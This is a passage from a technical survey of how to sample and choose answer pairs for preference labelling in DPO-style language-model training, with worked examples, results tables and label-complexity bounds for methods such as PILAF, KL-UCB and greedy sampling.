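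$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r))\,\nabla\Delta\hat r\big].$$

The first formula weights each pair by the error in its reward gap, and the second by the error in its win probability. For small errors, the second weight is the first multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve, $\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$. That slope is 0.25 when the model's rewards for the two answers are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3. DPO therefore gives a small error in a pair with a reward gap of 3 less than a fifth of the weight it gives the same error in a pair with equal rewards.

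Sampling can correct this by drawing each pair with a frequency proportional to $1/\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$. Because $1/\sigma'(z) = 2 + e^z + e^{-z}$, a mixture of two kinds of pairs has exactly the right frequencies. Ordinary pairs from $\pi_t$ supply the 2. The exponentials come from pairs in which one answer leans towards high implicit reward and the other towards low:

$$\pi^+(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)}}{Z^+}, \qquad \pi^-(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{-\hat r(y)}}{Z^-}.$$

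Feng and colleagues' theoretical version, T-PILAF, draws one answer from each of these policies with probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$ and otherwise draws both from $\pi_t$.

Shi and colleagues derive the same correction for a finite list of answers, but start from uniform sampling instead of sampling from $\pi_t$. For language models, they replace the uniform distribution with one proportional to $\pi_t^{2\beta}$ and sample at a temperature of $2\beta$, which raises all probabilities to the power $1/(2\beta)$ and so cancels the $\beta$ in the exponent.

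| Method | First answer, proportional to | Second answer, proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| PILAF | $\pi_t^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$ | $\pi_t^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$ |
| Shi and colleagues, in theory | $(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$ | $(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_t)^{\beta}$ |
| Shi and colleagues, in practice | $\pi_t^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$ | $\pi_t^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$ |

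In both practical methods the first distribution goes beyond the current policy, away from the reference, and the second lies between the two.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three one-token answers, U, V and W, and $\beta = 0.5$. At this value the two practical methods have the same distributions.

| Answer | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_t$ | Implicit reward | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ |
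|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 60% | 20% | −0.55 | 7.5% | 39.8% |
| V | 30% | 30% | 0 | 19.6% | 34.5% |
| W | 10% | 50% | 0.80 | 72.9% | 25.7% |

For W, the unnormalised weight under $\pi^+$ is $0.5^{1.5} \times 0.1^{-0.5} = 1.118$. The three weights add up to 1.533, which gives 72.9%.

| Pair | Both answers from $\pi_t$ | One from $\pi^+$, one from $\pi^-$ | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and V | 12.0% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
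| U and W | 20.0% | 31.0% | 25.5% |
| V and W | 30.0% | 30.2% | 30.1% |
| The same answer twice | 38.0% | 28.5% | 33.2% |

Comparisons of U with W, the pair furthest apart under the model, become about a quarter more common in the even mixture. The additional ones mostly replace useless comparisons of an answer with itself.

With the same probabilities but $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit gap between U and W shrinks from 1.35 to 0.27, and PILAF hardly changes anything, pairing U with W in 20.5% of its tilted pairs. Shi and colleagues' practical sampler still gives 31.0%, far more than the gradient argument supports. In real training, the policy moves further from the reference when $\beta$ is small, so implicit rewards stay substantial. Feng and colleagues' iterative run ended at a KL divergence of 25 with $\beta = 0.1$, giving an average implicit reward of 2.5.

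### Sampling token by token

For longer answers, both methods blend the two models one token at a time. Let $h_t$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ be their logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into next-token probabilities. PILAF generates the two answers from

$$\text{softmax}\big((1+\beta)h_t - \beta h_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{softmax}\big((1-\beta)h_t + \beta h_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

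Shi and colleagues use the weights $\tfrac32$ and $-\tfrac12$ for one answer and $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ for the other.

The softmax normalises at every token, whereas the formulas above normalise once over whole answers. The two agree for one-token answers but not in general. Feng and colleagues justify the step by assuming that DPO's link between reward and policy also holds for unfinished answers. Shi and colleagues justify it for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

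Practical PILAF also avoids computing $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ by using tilted pairs half the time. The correct share is at least half, because $Z^+Z^-$ is at least 1, and it can be much higher. It would be 73% if implicit rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Shi and colleagues set the ratio of ordinary to tilted pairs at $2 : (e^{m} + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is a reward margin that the developer chooses, so a larger margin means fewer ordinary pairs.

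### What better sampling guarantees

Feng and colleagues' first theorem says that under T-PILAF, with a loss that weights each prompt in proportion to $1+Z^+Z^-$,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla J + T_2,$$

where $\bar Z$ is a positive constant. If true and implicit rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$, and the gradient of the implicit reward has length at most $G$, the leftover term satisfies

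$$\|T_2\| \le \frac{0.1\,(1+e^{2R})\,G}{\bar Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\big[(\Delta r - \Delta\hat r)^2\big].$$

The error is quadratic, so the two gradients are closely aligned once the model's reward gaps are nearly right. The bound is not very informative far from the optimum, and its factor $0.1(1+e^{2R})$ grows from 0.8 at $R = 1$ to about 2,200 at $R = 5$.

That theorem concerns the average gradient, as if labels were unlimited. A second result covers $n$ labels and a model with $d$ parameters, assuming that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward. For large $n$, the shortfall in $J$ is of order $d/n$ with high probability. GSHF and XPO guarantee only $1/\sqrt{n}$, but their guarantees include finding good answers, whereas the $d/n$ rate applies to the last stage of training. The $d/n$ rate relies on sampling lopsided pairs more often to cancel the low information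 in their labels, and this cancellation is exact only if the policy that generates the pairs is already optimal.

Shi and colleagues ask instead how many gradient steps DPO needs. They assume a finite list of $K$ answers with a separate parameter for each, rewards between 0 and 1, a start at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a step size of $1/(\beta^2K)$. After $T$ steps, the error in every implicit reward gap is at most

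$$0.588^{\,T}\ \text{with uniform sampling}, \qquad 0.611^{\,2^T-1}\ \text{with their sampler}.$$

Bringing the error below one in a million takes 27 steps under the first bound and 5 under the second. With uniform sampling, errors shrink at different speeds for pairs on steep and flat parts of the logistic curve, so no single step size suits them all. The new sampling frequencies equalise these speeds, so one step of the right size leaves only an error proportional to the square of the previous one, as in Newton's method. A lower bound for three answers with rewards 0, ⅓ and 1 confirms that uniform sampling is slower.

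These results assume exact gradients, which would require knowing the true win probability of every pair. When the gradient contains random noise of scale $\nu$, below 1/576, the sampler reduces the error to about $14\nu$ in roughly $\log(1/\nu)$ steps, provided it also discards some of the most lopsided pairs. Shi and colleagues leave a matching limit for uniform sampling with noise as an open problem, so their theory does not establish that the new sampler needs fewer labels. They also treat uniform sampling as equivalent to ordinary online DPO under a suitable weighting of answers, but they do this by analogy, without proving it.

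Neither theory covers answers that $\pi_t$ almost never gives. At the start of training, $\pi_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling. In Xie and colleagues' counterexample, PILAF would get stuck at the reference policy, just as online DPO does.

### PILAF against ordinary sampling

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the preferred answers in Anthropic's public preference dataset, then ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on the dataset's 161,000 prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results. In the iterative setting, all methods shared a first round of ordinary sampling and were compared on the second, with one labelled pair per prompt. In the online setting, the reward model labelled new pairs at every training step.

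| Sampling rule | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from $\pi_t$ | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with XPO's bonus | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

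(The last figure for XPO looks like an error, since its reward and KL divergence give −8.07.)

PILAF has the highest $J$ in both settings. Most of its lead over ordinary sampling comes from staying closer to the reference policy. In the iterative run, 1.02 of the 1.38-point gain comes from a smaller KL penalty and 0.36 from higher reward. In the online run, the reward gain is only 0.08. PILAF follows a similar reward-KL curve to best-of-8 in the online setting, but gets further along it in the same number of steps.

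The gap widened when training began from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset. From that starting point, online DPO with PILAF reached a $J$ of −6.19, compared with −7.93 for ordinary sampling and −7.28 for best-of-8.

The tables give no error bars. The best-of-8 baseline is also weaker than the one in *RLHF Workflow*, because it ranks answers by the policy's own implicit reward instead of a reward model's scores. Feng and colleagues chose this baseline because they treat the labeller as a stand-in for people who can only compare two answers. This is reasonable for human labelling, but it leaves open whether PILAF beats the *RLHF Workflow* method when a reward model does the labelling.

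### The mixed sampler over three rounds

Shi and colleagues ran three rounds on two sets of prompts, with three random seeds. The same reward model labelled the pairs and compared the final model's answers with the starting model's. The figures are win rates on test prompts after the third round, with the spread across seeds.

| Sampling rule | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt dataset |
|---|---|---|
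| Both from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from $\pi_t$ | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

The paper's headline gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points are over the first row, where both answers always come from the reference policy. The gains over iterative DPO, in the second row, are 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point gain is within the variation between seeds.

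The third row fits the argument about weak partners. On the Iterative-Prompt dataset, pairing $\pi_t$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was ahead after two rounds, with 80.3% against 77.5% for drawing both answers from $\pi_t$. It then gained less than two points in the third round, while drawing both answers from $\pi_t$ gained six.

The labels in these runs were also unusually informative, because the loss used the win probability implied by the reward model's scores instead of a single winner per pair. This removes the random noise in the labels, which is the part of the problem that Shi and colleagues' theory handles least well. People cannot provide such labels directly.

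Feng and colleagues did not test PILAF against this sampler, on the grounds that it has many more settings to tune. The published results therefore don't show whether a tilt of $\beta$ or of one half works better.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Without changing how the model samples, a developer can also generate more answers than the labeller will see and pick the most useful pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) studies this approach in the first round, before any labels exist, when PILAF has no effect.

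Their criterion resembles GSHF's measure of uncertainty. A plan $D$ assigns a probability to each available pair. In the simplest case, where a policy's logits are a weighted sum of known features $\phi$, the plan produces the matrix

$$\Sigma_D = \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))^\top\big],$$

and the best plan minimises $\text{tr}(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1})$, where $I$ is the covariance of the features of the answers that the optimal policy gives. This trace equals half the average squared uncertainty, $\|\phi(y)-\phi(y')\|^2_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$, over two answers from that policy. A pair is informative if it reduces uncertainty about differences between answers that the finished model will actually give.

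Han and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall after $n$ labels is at most a constant times $\text{tr}(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1})/n$. They also prove that, on average over possible rewards, no method using the same plan can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. They assume that the model can represent the optimal policy, that its logits are bounded and smooth, and that the plan covers every direction in which the reward could vary. The constants depend on those bounds and may be large.

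By this criterion, rare answers often need more labels than ordinary sampling provides. For the earlier prompt, the reference policy gives A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, and here $I$ describes that policy. If the developer draws two different answers from it, C appears in 1% of comparisons. The best plan raises this to 11% and lowers the trace by 44%, so the same bound holds with 44% fewer labels. T-PILAF gathers information about each difference in proportion to its effect on $J$, which by this criterion uses more labels than necessary.

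Since the optimal policy is unknown, Han and colleagues use the reference policy in its place to calculate the plan. The result is within a constant factor of the best plan, but that factor depends on how far training moves the model. The method also selects only from answers that the reference policy has generated. A pool of eight answers to the prompt above would contain C less than 1% of the time.

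The full procedure is:

1. Generate a pool of answers to each prompt with the reference policy.
2. Run the model on each answer and take its last hidden state as the features.
3. Estimate $I$ from these features and the model's own probabilities.
4. Find the pair weights that minimise the trace, using a standard iterative optimiser.
5. Draw pairs according to those weights, have them labelled and train with DPO.

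In simulations, plans based on the reference policy did almost as well as plans based on the true optimum. Choosing pairs uniformly required more labels, and choosing answers in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did worst. Developers normally use something close to this last rule in the first round.

The next test used GPT-2 Large to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and 175 labels per run. In one version, tested over 30 independent runs, the method chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. In the other, tested over 80 independent runs, it chose one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. Both versions gave higher reward at a given KL divergence than arbitrary choices did.

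The largest test trained Pythia 2.8B on pairs selected from 160,800 that people had already labelled in Anthropic's preference dataset. With both 50% and 60% of the pairs, the selected data produced a higher win rate than the baseline at all three sampling temperatures, as judged by GPT-4.1. Each win rate is based on 500 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 points. The baseline used the first 50% or 60% of the file rather than a random sample, which could matter because the dataset combines comparisons about helpfulness with others about harmlessness.

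### When extra sampling pays for itself

An ordinary pair requires generating two answers. Sampling a token from a blended distribution requires running both models, so a tilted pair takes as much computation as four ordinary answers. PILAF uses tilted pairs half of the time, so it averages the equivalent of three answers per pair. Shi and colleagues' sampler requires the equivalent of three to four, depending on the margin. Han and colleagues generate eight answers per label when they select answers and about eleven when they select prompts.

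Suppose a label costs $\ell$ times as much as an answer. Ignoring the cost of training, a method that generates the equivalent of $k$ answers per label costs less than one that generates two if it reduces the number of labels by a fraction greater than $(k-2)/(k+\ell)$.

| Method | $k$ | Free labels | Label costs 10 answers | Label costs 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILAF | 3 | 33% | 8% | 1% |
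| Shi and colleagues, at most | 4 | 50% | 14% | 2% |
| Han and colleagues, choosing answers | 8 | 75% | 33% | 6% |
| Han and colleagues, choosing prompts | 11.4 | 83% | 44% | 8% |

Even small savings in labels would justify using any of these methods when humans do the labelling. If a reward model provides the labels instead, the requirements are close to those in the "free labels" column, because a reward model can score an answer faster than a language model can write one.

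Feng and colleagues claim a saving of over 40% in labelling and computing costs, which would be enough in every case. The figure comes from the iterative run, where PILAF matched the baselines' final reward after about 40% less training. But the developers label all the pairs before a round of training begins, so stopping early does not reduce the labelling cost. According to the paper's appendix, DPO training ran for two epochs, so the model would have seen every pair by the time it matched the baselines. Showing a saving in labels would require a run with fewer labelled prompts.

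Shi and colleagues report better results for the same number of rounds, but they don't report matching earlier results with fewer labels. Han and colleagues fix the number of labels, and their film-review test is the most direct evidence that choosing pairs can improve results when labels are limited. That test needed four to six times as many generated answers per label as ordinary sampling, and its labels came from an inexpensive classifier. In the test with human labels, people had already judged the whole pool, so the selection reduced the amount of training but not of labelling.

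## When sampling without an exploration bonus is enough

Exploration bonuses, blended samplers and pair selection all add overhead, and Dong and colleagues got good results without any of them. Since late 2024, several papers have proved that plain sampling can be efficient because the KL penalty reduces the number of labels a learner needs. These results are compatible with the proof that online DPO can run exponentially long without making progress, because each new guarantee assumes good coverage, adds a bonus or contains a factor that becomes very large when $\beta$ is small.

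### Why the reward error enters squared

Suppose the learner's estimated reward is $r + \Delta$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\Delta(y)$ is the error on answer $y$. The optimal policy for this estimate is $\hat\pi \propto \pi^* e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and its shortfall is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. To calculate it, let $K(s) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{s\Delta/\beta}]$, and let $\pi_s \propto \pi^* e^{s\Delta/\beta}$ be the policies that lie between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. The first derivative of $K$ is the average of $\Delta/\beta$ under $\pi_s$, and the second is its variance. The KL divergence is $K'(1) - K(1)$, which equals $\int_0^1 s\,K''(s)\,ds$, so

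$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac1\beta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)\,ds \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)}{2\beta}.$$

A reward error of size $\Delta$ moves probability towards overrated answers in proportion to $\Delta/\beta$, and each unit of probability moved adds a loss proportional to $\Delta$, so the total loss is proportional to $\Delta^2/\beta$. Without the KL penalty, a tiny error can move all the probability from one answer to another.

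In the example with answers A and B at $\beta = 0.5$, overestimating the reward gap by 0.2 lowers the KL-penalized objective by 0.010. Doubling the overestimate to 0.4 lowers the objective by 0.039, about four times as much.

The variance of a fitted reward typically shrinks like $c/n$ with $n$ labels, for some constant $c$. If the shortfall is proportional to the size of the error, reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes about $c/\varepsilon^2$ labels. If the shortfall is proportional to the squared error, reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes about $c/(2\beta\varepsilon)$ labels. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second number is one twentieth of the first.

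The advantage disappears when $\beta$ is small compared with the errors. The table assumes that every error is either +0.1 or −0.1, so the variance is at most 0.01 and the shortfall is at most 0.2, the gap between the largest and smallest errors.

| $\beta$ | Estimate from the variance | Limit from the size of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

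At $\beta = 0.01$ the quadratic estimate is worse than the simple limit and therefore useless.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to use this effect to prove a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for learning from preferences. They argue that earlier analyses, including the one for GSHF, arrived at $1/\varepsilon^2$ because they borrowed techniques from problems without a KL penalty. They also prove a lower bound. With $N$ candidate reward functions, some problems require any method to collect at least about

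$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

labels, for $\beta$ below 1/4 and $\varepsilon$ below 1/256. The fast rate therefore applies only when the target error is smaller than $\beta$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same switch in problems with many successive decisions, where a sample size of order $1/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ is enough.

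The formula for the shortfall measures the variance under policies between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$, but the labels may come from other policies that rarely give the same answers as these.

### Two batches of labels

Zhao and colleagues deal with this mismatch by sampling in two stages:

1. Draw two answers from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each of $m$ prompts and have the pairs labelled.
2. Fit a reward by maximum likelihood and compute its optimal policy, $\pi_1$.
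3. Draw two answers from $\pi_1$ for each of $n$ new prompts and have these pairs labelled.
4. Fit the reward again to all $m+n$ pairs and return its optimal policy.

Apart from the explicit reward model, this is iterative DPO with two rounds and a fixed reference policy. It has no bonus and no measure of uncertainty.

The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry labels, rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. It also needs coverage, which Zhao and colleagues measure through rewards instead of policies. Their constant $D^2$ is the smallest number such that, for any two candidate rewards $r$ and $r'$ and every answer $y$,

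$$\big(r'(y) - r(y) - b\big)^2 \le D^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r' - r),$$

where $b$ is an offset that may differ from prompt to prompt. A small $D^2$ means that two rewards which look alike on the reference policy's answers are alike everywhere. For A and B, $D^2$ is at most 9. Adding the answer C, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, raises it to at least 250 if C's reward is unrelated to the others.

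Zhao and colleagues prove that the two-stage method comes within a constant factor of the target $\varepsilon$ with

$$m \sim \frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\,e^{R_{\max}}\log N \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \sim \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\,e^{R_{\max}}\log N.$$

The first batch brings the reward error below about $\beta$ for every answer. After that, no policy between the final one and the optimum can give an answer more than $e^4$ (about 55) times as often as $\pi_1$ does. The second batch therefore contains the answers on which errors still matter.

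Coverage adds a term to the bound instead of multiplying it. With $D^2 = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $D^2/\beta^2$ is 1,000 whatever the target $\varepsilon$. The factor $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ is 1,000 for a target of 0.01 and 10,000 for a target of 0.001. Song and colleagues instead measure coverage by the largest ratio between policies, and the available bound for that measure still multiplies the coverage constant by $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$.

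This guarantee doesn't contradict the lower bound for online DPO. In the lower bound's counterexample with $\beta = 0.01$, the reference policy gives the good answer about four times in a million, so $D^2$ is at least 67,000. The first batch would then need hundreds of millions of labels, far more than the 134,000 rounds for which online DPO can be stuck.

Whether real reference models have good coverage is an empirical question. Zhao and colleagues point out that picking the best of several answers from the reference model is competitive with well-tuned PPO in open-ended conversation, and that such models can solve most mathematics problems if allowed several attempts. This evidence covers only answers that appear within a modest number of samples, not the rare answers for which exploration matters most.

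The simulations also start from good coverage: the reference policy chooses uniformly among five answers, so no answer is rare. With the same number of labels, two-stage sampling had a much smaller shortfall than sampling only from the reference policy.

### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

In 2025 the same group removed the coverage assumption, but brought back the bonus. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that receives a noisy numerical reward for each answer instead of a comparison. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, draws one answer per round from $\pi_t$, fits the reward by least squares and adds a bonus $b_t$ that is large where the data leave the reward uncertain. The next policy is $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\hat r_t + b_t)/\beta}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret after $T$ rounds is,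 with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,d_E\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The *eluder dimension*, $d_E$, measures how often a learner that has fitted all its earlier data can still be wrong about a new answer. For $K$ answers with unrelated rewards, it is about $K\log T$. The bound has no coverage constant and no $e^{1/\beta}$, and regret grows logarithmically in $T$ instead of like $\sqrt T$. The number of labels needed again scales as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in XPO's guarantee.

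The bonus makes this possible by ensuring that the estimate is almost never below the true reward, so $\Delta$ is almost never negative. When $\Delta$ is nonnegative, shifting probability towards answers with larger $\Delta$ can only raise the average squared error. Among the policies between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_t$, $\pi_t$ therefore has the largest average squared error, and the learner collects its data from $\pi_t$.

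Without a bonus, the learner may underrate a good answer and then rarely sample it, as in the earlier example of an unlucky first label.

Zhao and colleagues expect standard techniques to extend their results to comparisons. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result, also using an exploration bonus, for labellers who randomly flip some of their labels to protect their privacy. Flipping 27% of the labels multiplies the number needed by about 4.7.

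### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop the bonus and keep the logarithmic regret. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one answer from $\pi_t$ and one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and have the pair labelled.
2. Fit the reward to all the pairs so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Set $\pi_{t+1}$ to the optimal policy for the fitted reward.

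They call this *greedy* because the learner uses its best estimate as it is, with nothing added for uncertainty. The sampling rule is the same as XPO's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite set of candidates that includes the true reward, the regret is at most of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The proof uses the limit that the KL penalty sets on every policy that could be optimal. With rewards in this range, the probability that such a policy assigns to any answer is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the probability under the reference policy. Wu and colleagues use this ratio to bound the error under any candidate policy by $e^{1/\beta}$ times the error under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

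Exploration in this method comes from the reference policy, so the bound is useful at $\beta = 1$, where the factor is 2.7, but not at $\beta = 0.1$, where it is about 22,000. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the same result with the larger factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is nearly five billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

Wu and colleagues also analyse greedy learning from a fixed dataset, and there they state the constants. If both answers in each pair come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is enough to have

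$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labels. The table applies this formula to 100 candidate rewards, a target of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure. The last column gives the most that the untrained reference policy can fall short of the optimum when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| $\beta$ | Labels that guarantee a shortfall below 0.01 | Largest shortfall without training |
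|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92,000 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 million | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 billion | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 60 trillion | 0.67 |

The guarantee is useful only when there is little to gain from training. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy stays so close to the reference policy that a fixed dataset is enough. At $\beta = 0.1$, which most iterative DPO experiments use, the guarantee is not useful.

Wu and colleagues call for further study of whether the exponential factor is necessary. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the good answer once in 6,300 times, which suggests that greedy sampling cannot avoid this factor. Until that answer comes up, the labels are consistent with all rewards being equal, so a greedy learner may stay at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as online DPO does. If one lowers $\beta$ and makes the good answer rarer in proportion to $e^{-1/\beta}$, the wait for it grows in proportion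 to $e^{1/\beta}$. An exploration bonus shortens the wait to a few rounds because the unseen answer starts with a high estimated reward.

In simulations with six answers, greedy sampling and optimistic methods had very similar regret, though greedy sampling did slightly worse over time. These runs used $\beta = 1$, where exploration is easy, so they confirm the theory in that setting but don't test small values of $\beta$.

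### When greedy sampling has the better bound

Greedy sampling can also have an advantage over a bonus. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. For a learner that receives numerical rewards and draws every answer from $\pi_t$, regret is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The probabilities that any two candidate policies give an answer differ by at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, so the answers from earlier rounds always cover those of the current policy to some degree. After $t$ rounds the expected squared error is therefore at most about $e^{2/\beta}/t$, and summing this over the rounds gives a logarithmic bound. Wang and colleagues extend the result to comparisons.

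Compared with KL-UCB, this bound replaces $d_E$ with $e^{2/\beta}\log T$. For $K$ unrelated answers, greedy sampling has the better bound when $e^{2/\beta}$ is below $K$. With 4,096 answers, this requires $\beta$ above 0.24. At $\beta = 0.1$, it requires more than 485 million answers. The number of possible text answers easily exceeds that, but both bounds are then far too large to be useful unless the answers share structure that the reward model can learn.

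Ji and colleagues determine almost exactly what is achievable with $K$ unrelated answers and numerical rewards. They analyse a version of KL-UCB and prove lower bounds that match its regret up to logarithmic factors:

$$\text{regret} \sim \begin{cases} K/\beta & \text{if } \beta \ge \sqrt{K/T},\\[2pt] \sqrt{KT} & \text{if } \beta < \sqrt{K/T}.\end{cases}$$

With ten answers and 10,000 rounds, the boundary is at $\beta = 0.03$. Below it, the penalty is too weak to help, and regret is the same as without a penalty. The boundary falls as training gets longer, so the penalty eventually helps at any fixed $\beta$.

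### Where each bound hides the rare answers

All of these methods have to learn about answers that the reference policy seldom gives, and their bounds account for this in different places. The table omits logarithms, constants and the factor $e^{R_{\max}}$.

| Method | Source of the answers | Bonus | Labels needed | Where the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | Both from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then both from $\pi_1$ | No | $D^2/\beta^2 + 1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $\beta$ near 0.1 or above, if $D^2$ is small |
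| KL-UCB | One from $\pi_t$ | Yes | $d_E/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $\beta$ above $\varepsilon$, if $d_E$ is small |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | One from $\pi_t$, one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | No | $e^{1/\beta}\,d_E/\varepsilon$ | $\beta$ above roughly 0.2 |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | One from $\pi_t$ | No | $e^{2/\beta}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $\beta$ above roughly 0.4 |

The limits in the last column are rough because they depend on how many labels a developer can afford. If Ji and colleagues' version of the third bound is correct, its limit is closer to 0.4.

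A coverage constant can be as large as the exponential factor it replaces. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio it uses to measure coverage of the optimal policy has the same limit, $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is 10 in the example with A and B, but about 4,900 for the answer that appears once in 6,300 times. A guarantee stated in terms of coverage is still an improvement because its bound depends on the problem and is small for easy problems, even when $\beta$ is small.

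When the dataset is fixed, pessimism has the role that the bonus has online. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses a learner that makes $H$ decisions in a row. Without pessimism, the bound has the $1/\varepsilon$ rate but includes a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, which for a single decision is $e^{2/\beta}$ again. Pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty term from the estimates, removes this factor, but the bound still contains a coverage constant for the optimal policy.

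The KL penalty doesn't help when one answer is so much better than the other that the label carries little information. The two-stage bound contains $e^{R_{\max}}$ explicitly. Wu and colleagues avoid this term by limiting rewards to between 0 and 1, so the better answer wins at most 73% of the time.

### Fast rates for the penalised objective only

All the fast rates apply to $J$, which includes the KL penalty. Ji and colleagues warn that a method with logarithmic regret on this objective may do poorly on reward alone. With A and B at $\beta = 0.5$, the policy that maximizes $J$ still gives the worse answer 55% of the time.

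*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts a guarantee about $J$ into one about reward for greedy sampling in a related setting. If every policy under consideration has a KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of at most $D_{\text{ref}}$, the average shortfall in reward is at most the average shortfall in $J$ plus $\beta D_{\text{ref}}$. The second term goes to zero only if $\beta$ shrinks toward zero as training goes on.

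With a bonus, setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ makes both terms fall at about that rate, the usual one for problems without a penalty. This choice doesn't work for greedy sampling, because the bound on its total regret exceeds $T$ once $\beta$ drops below $1/\log T$. So $\beta$ has to stay at or above $1/\log T$, and the second term falls no faster than $D_{\text{ref}}/\log T$. For A and B, where $D_{\text{ref}} = \log 10$, that term would still be 0.17 after a million rounds.

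## Preferences that no single reward can explain

Almost all the guarantees so far assume that every answer has a reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Other methods drop the reward and look for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy.

### Three answers in a circle

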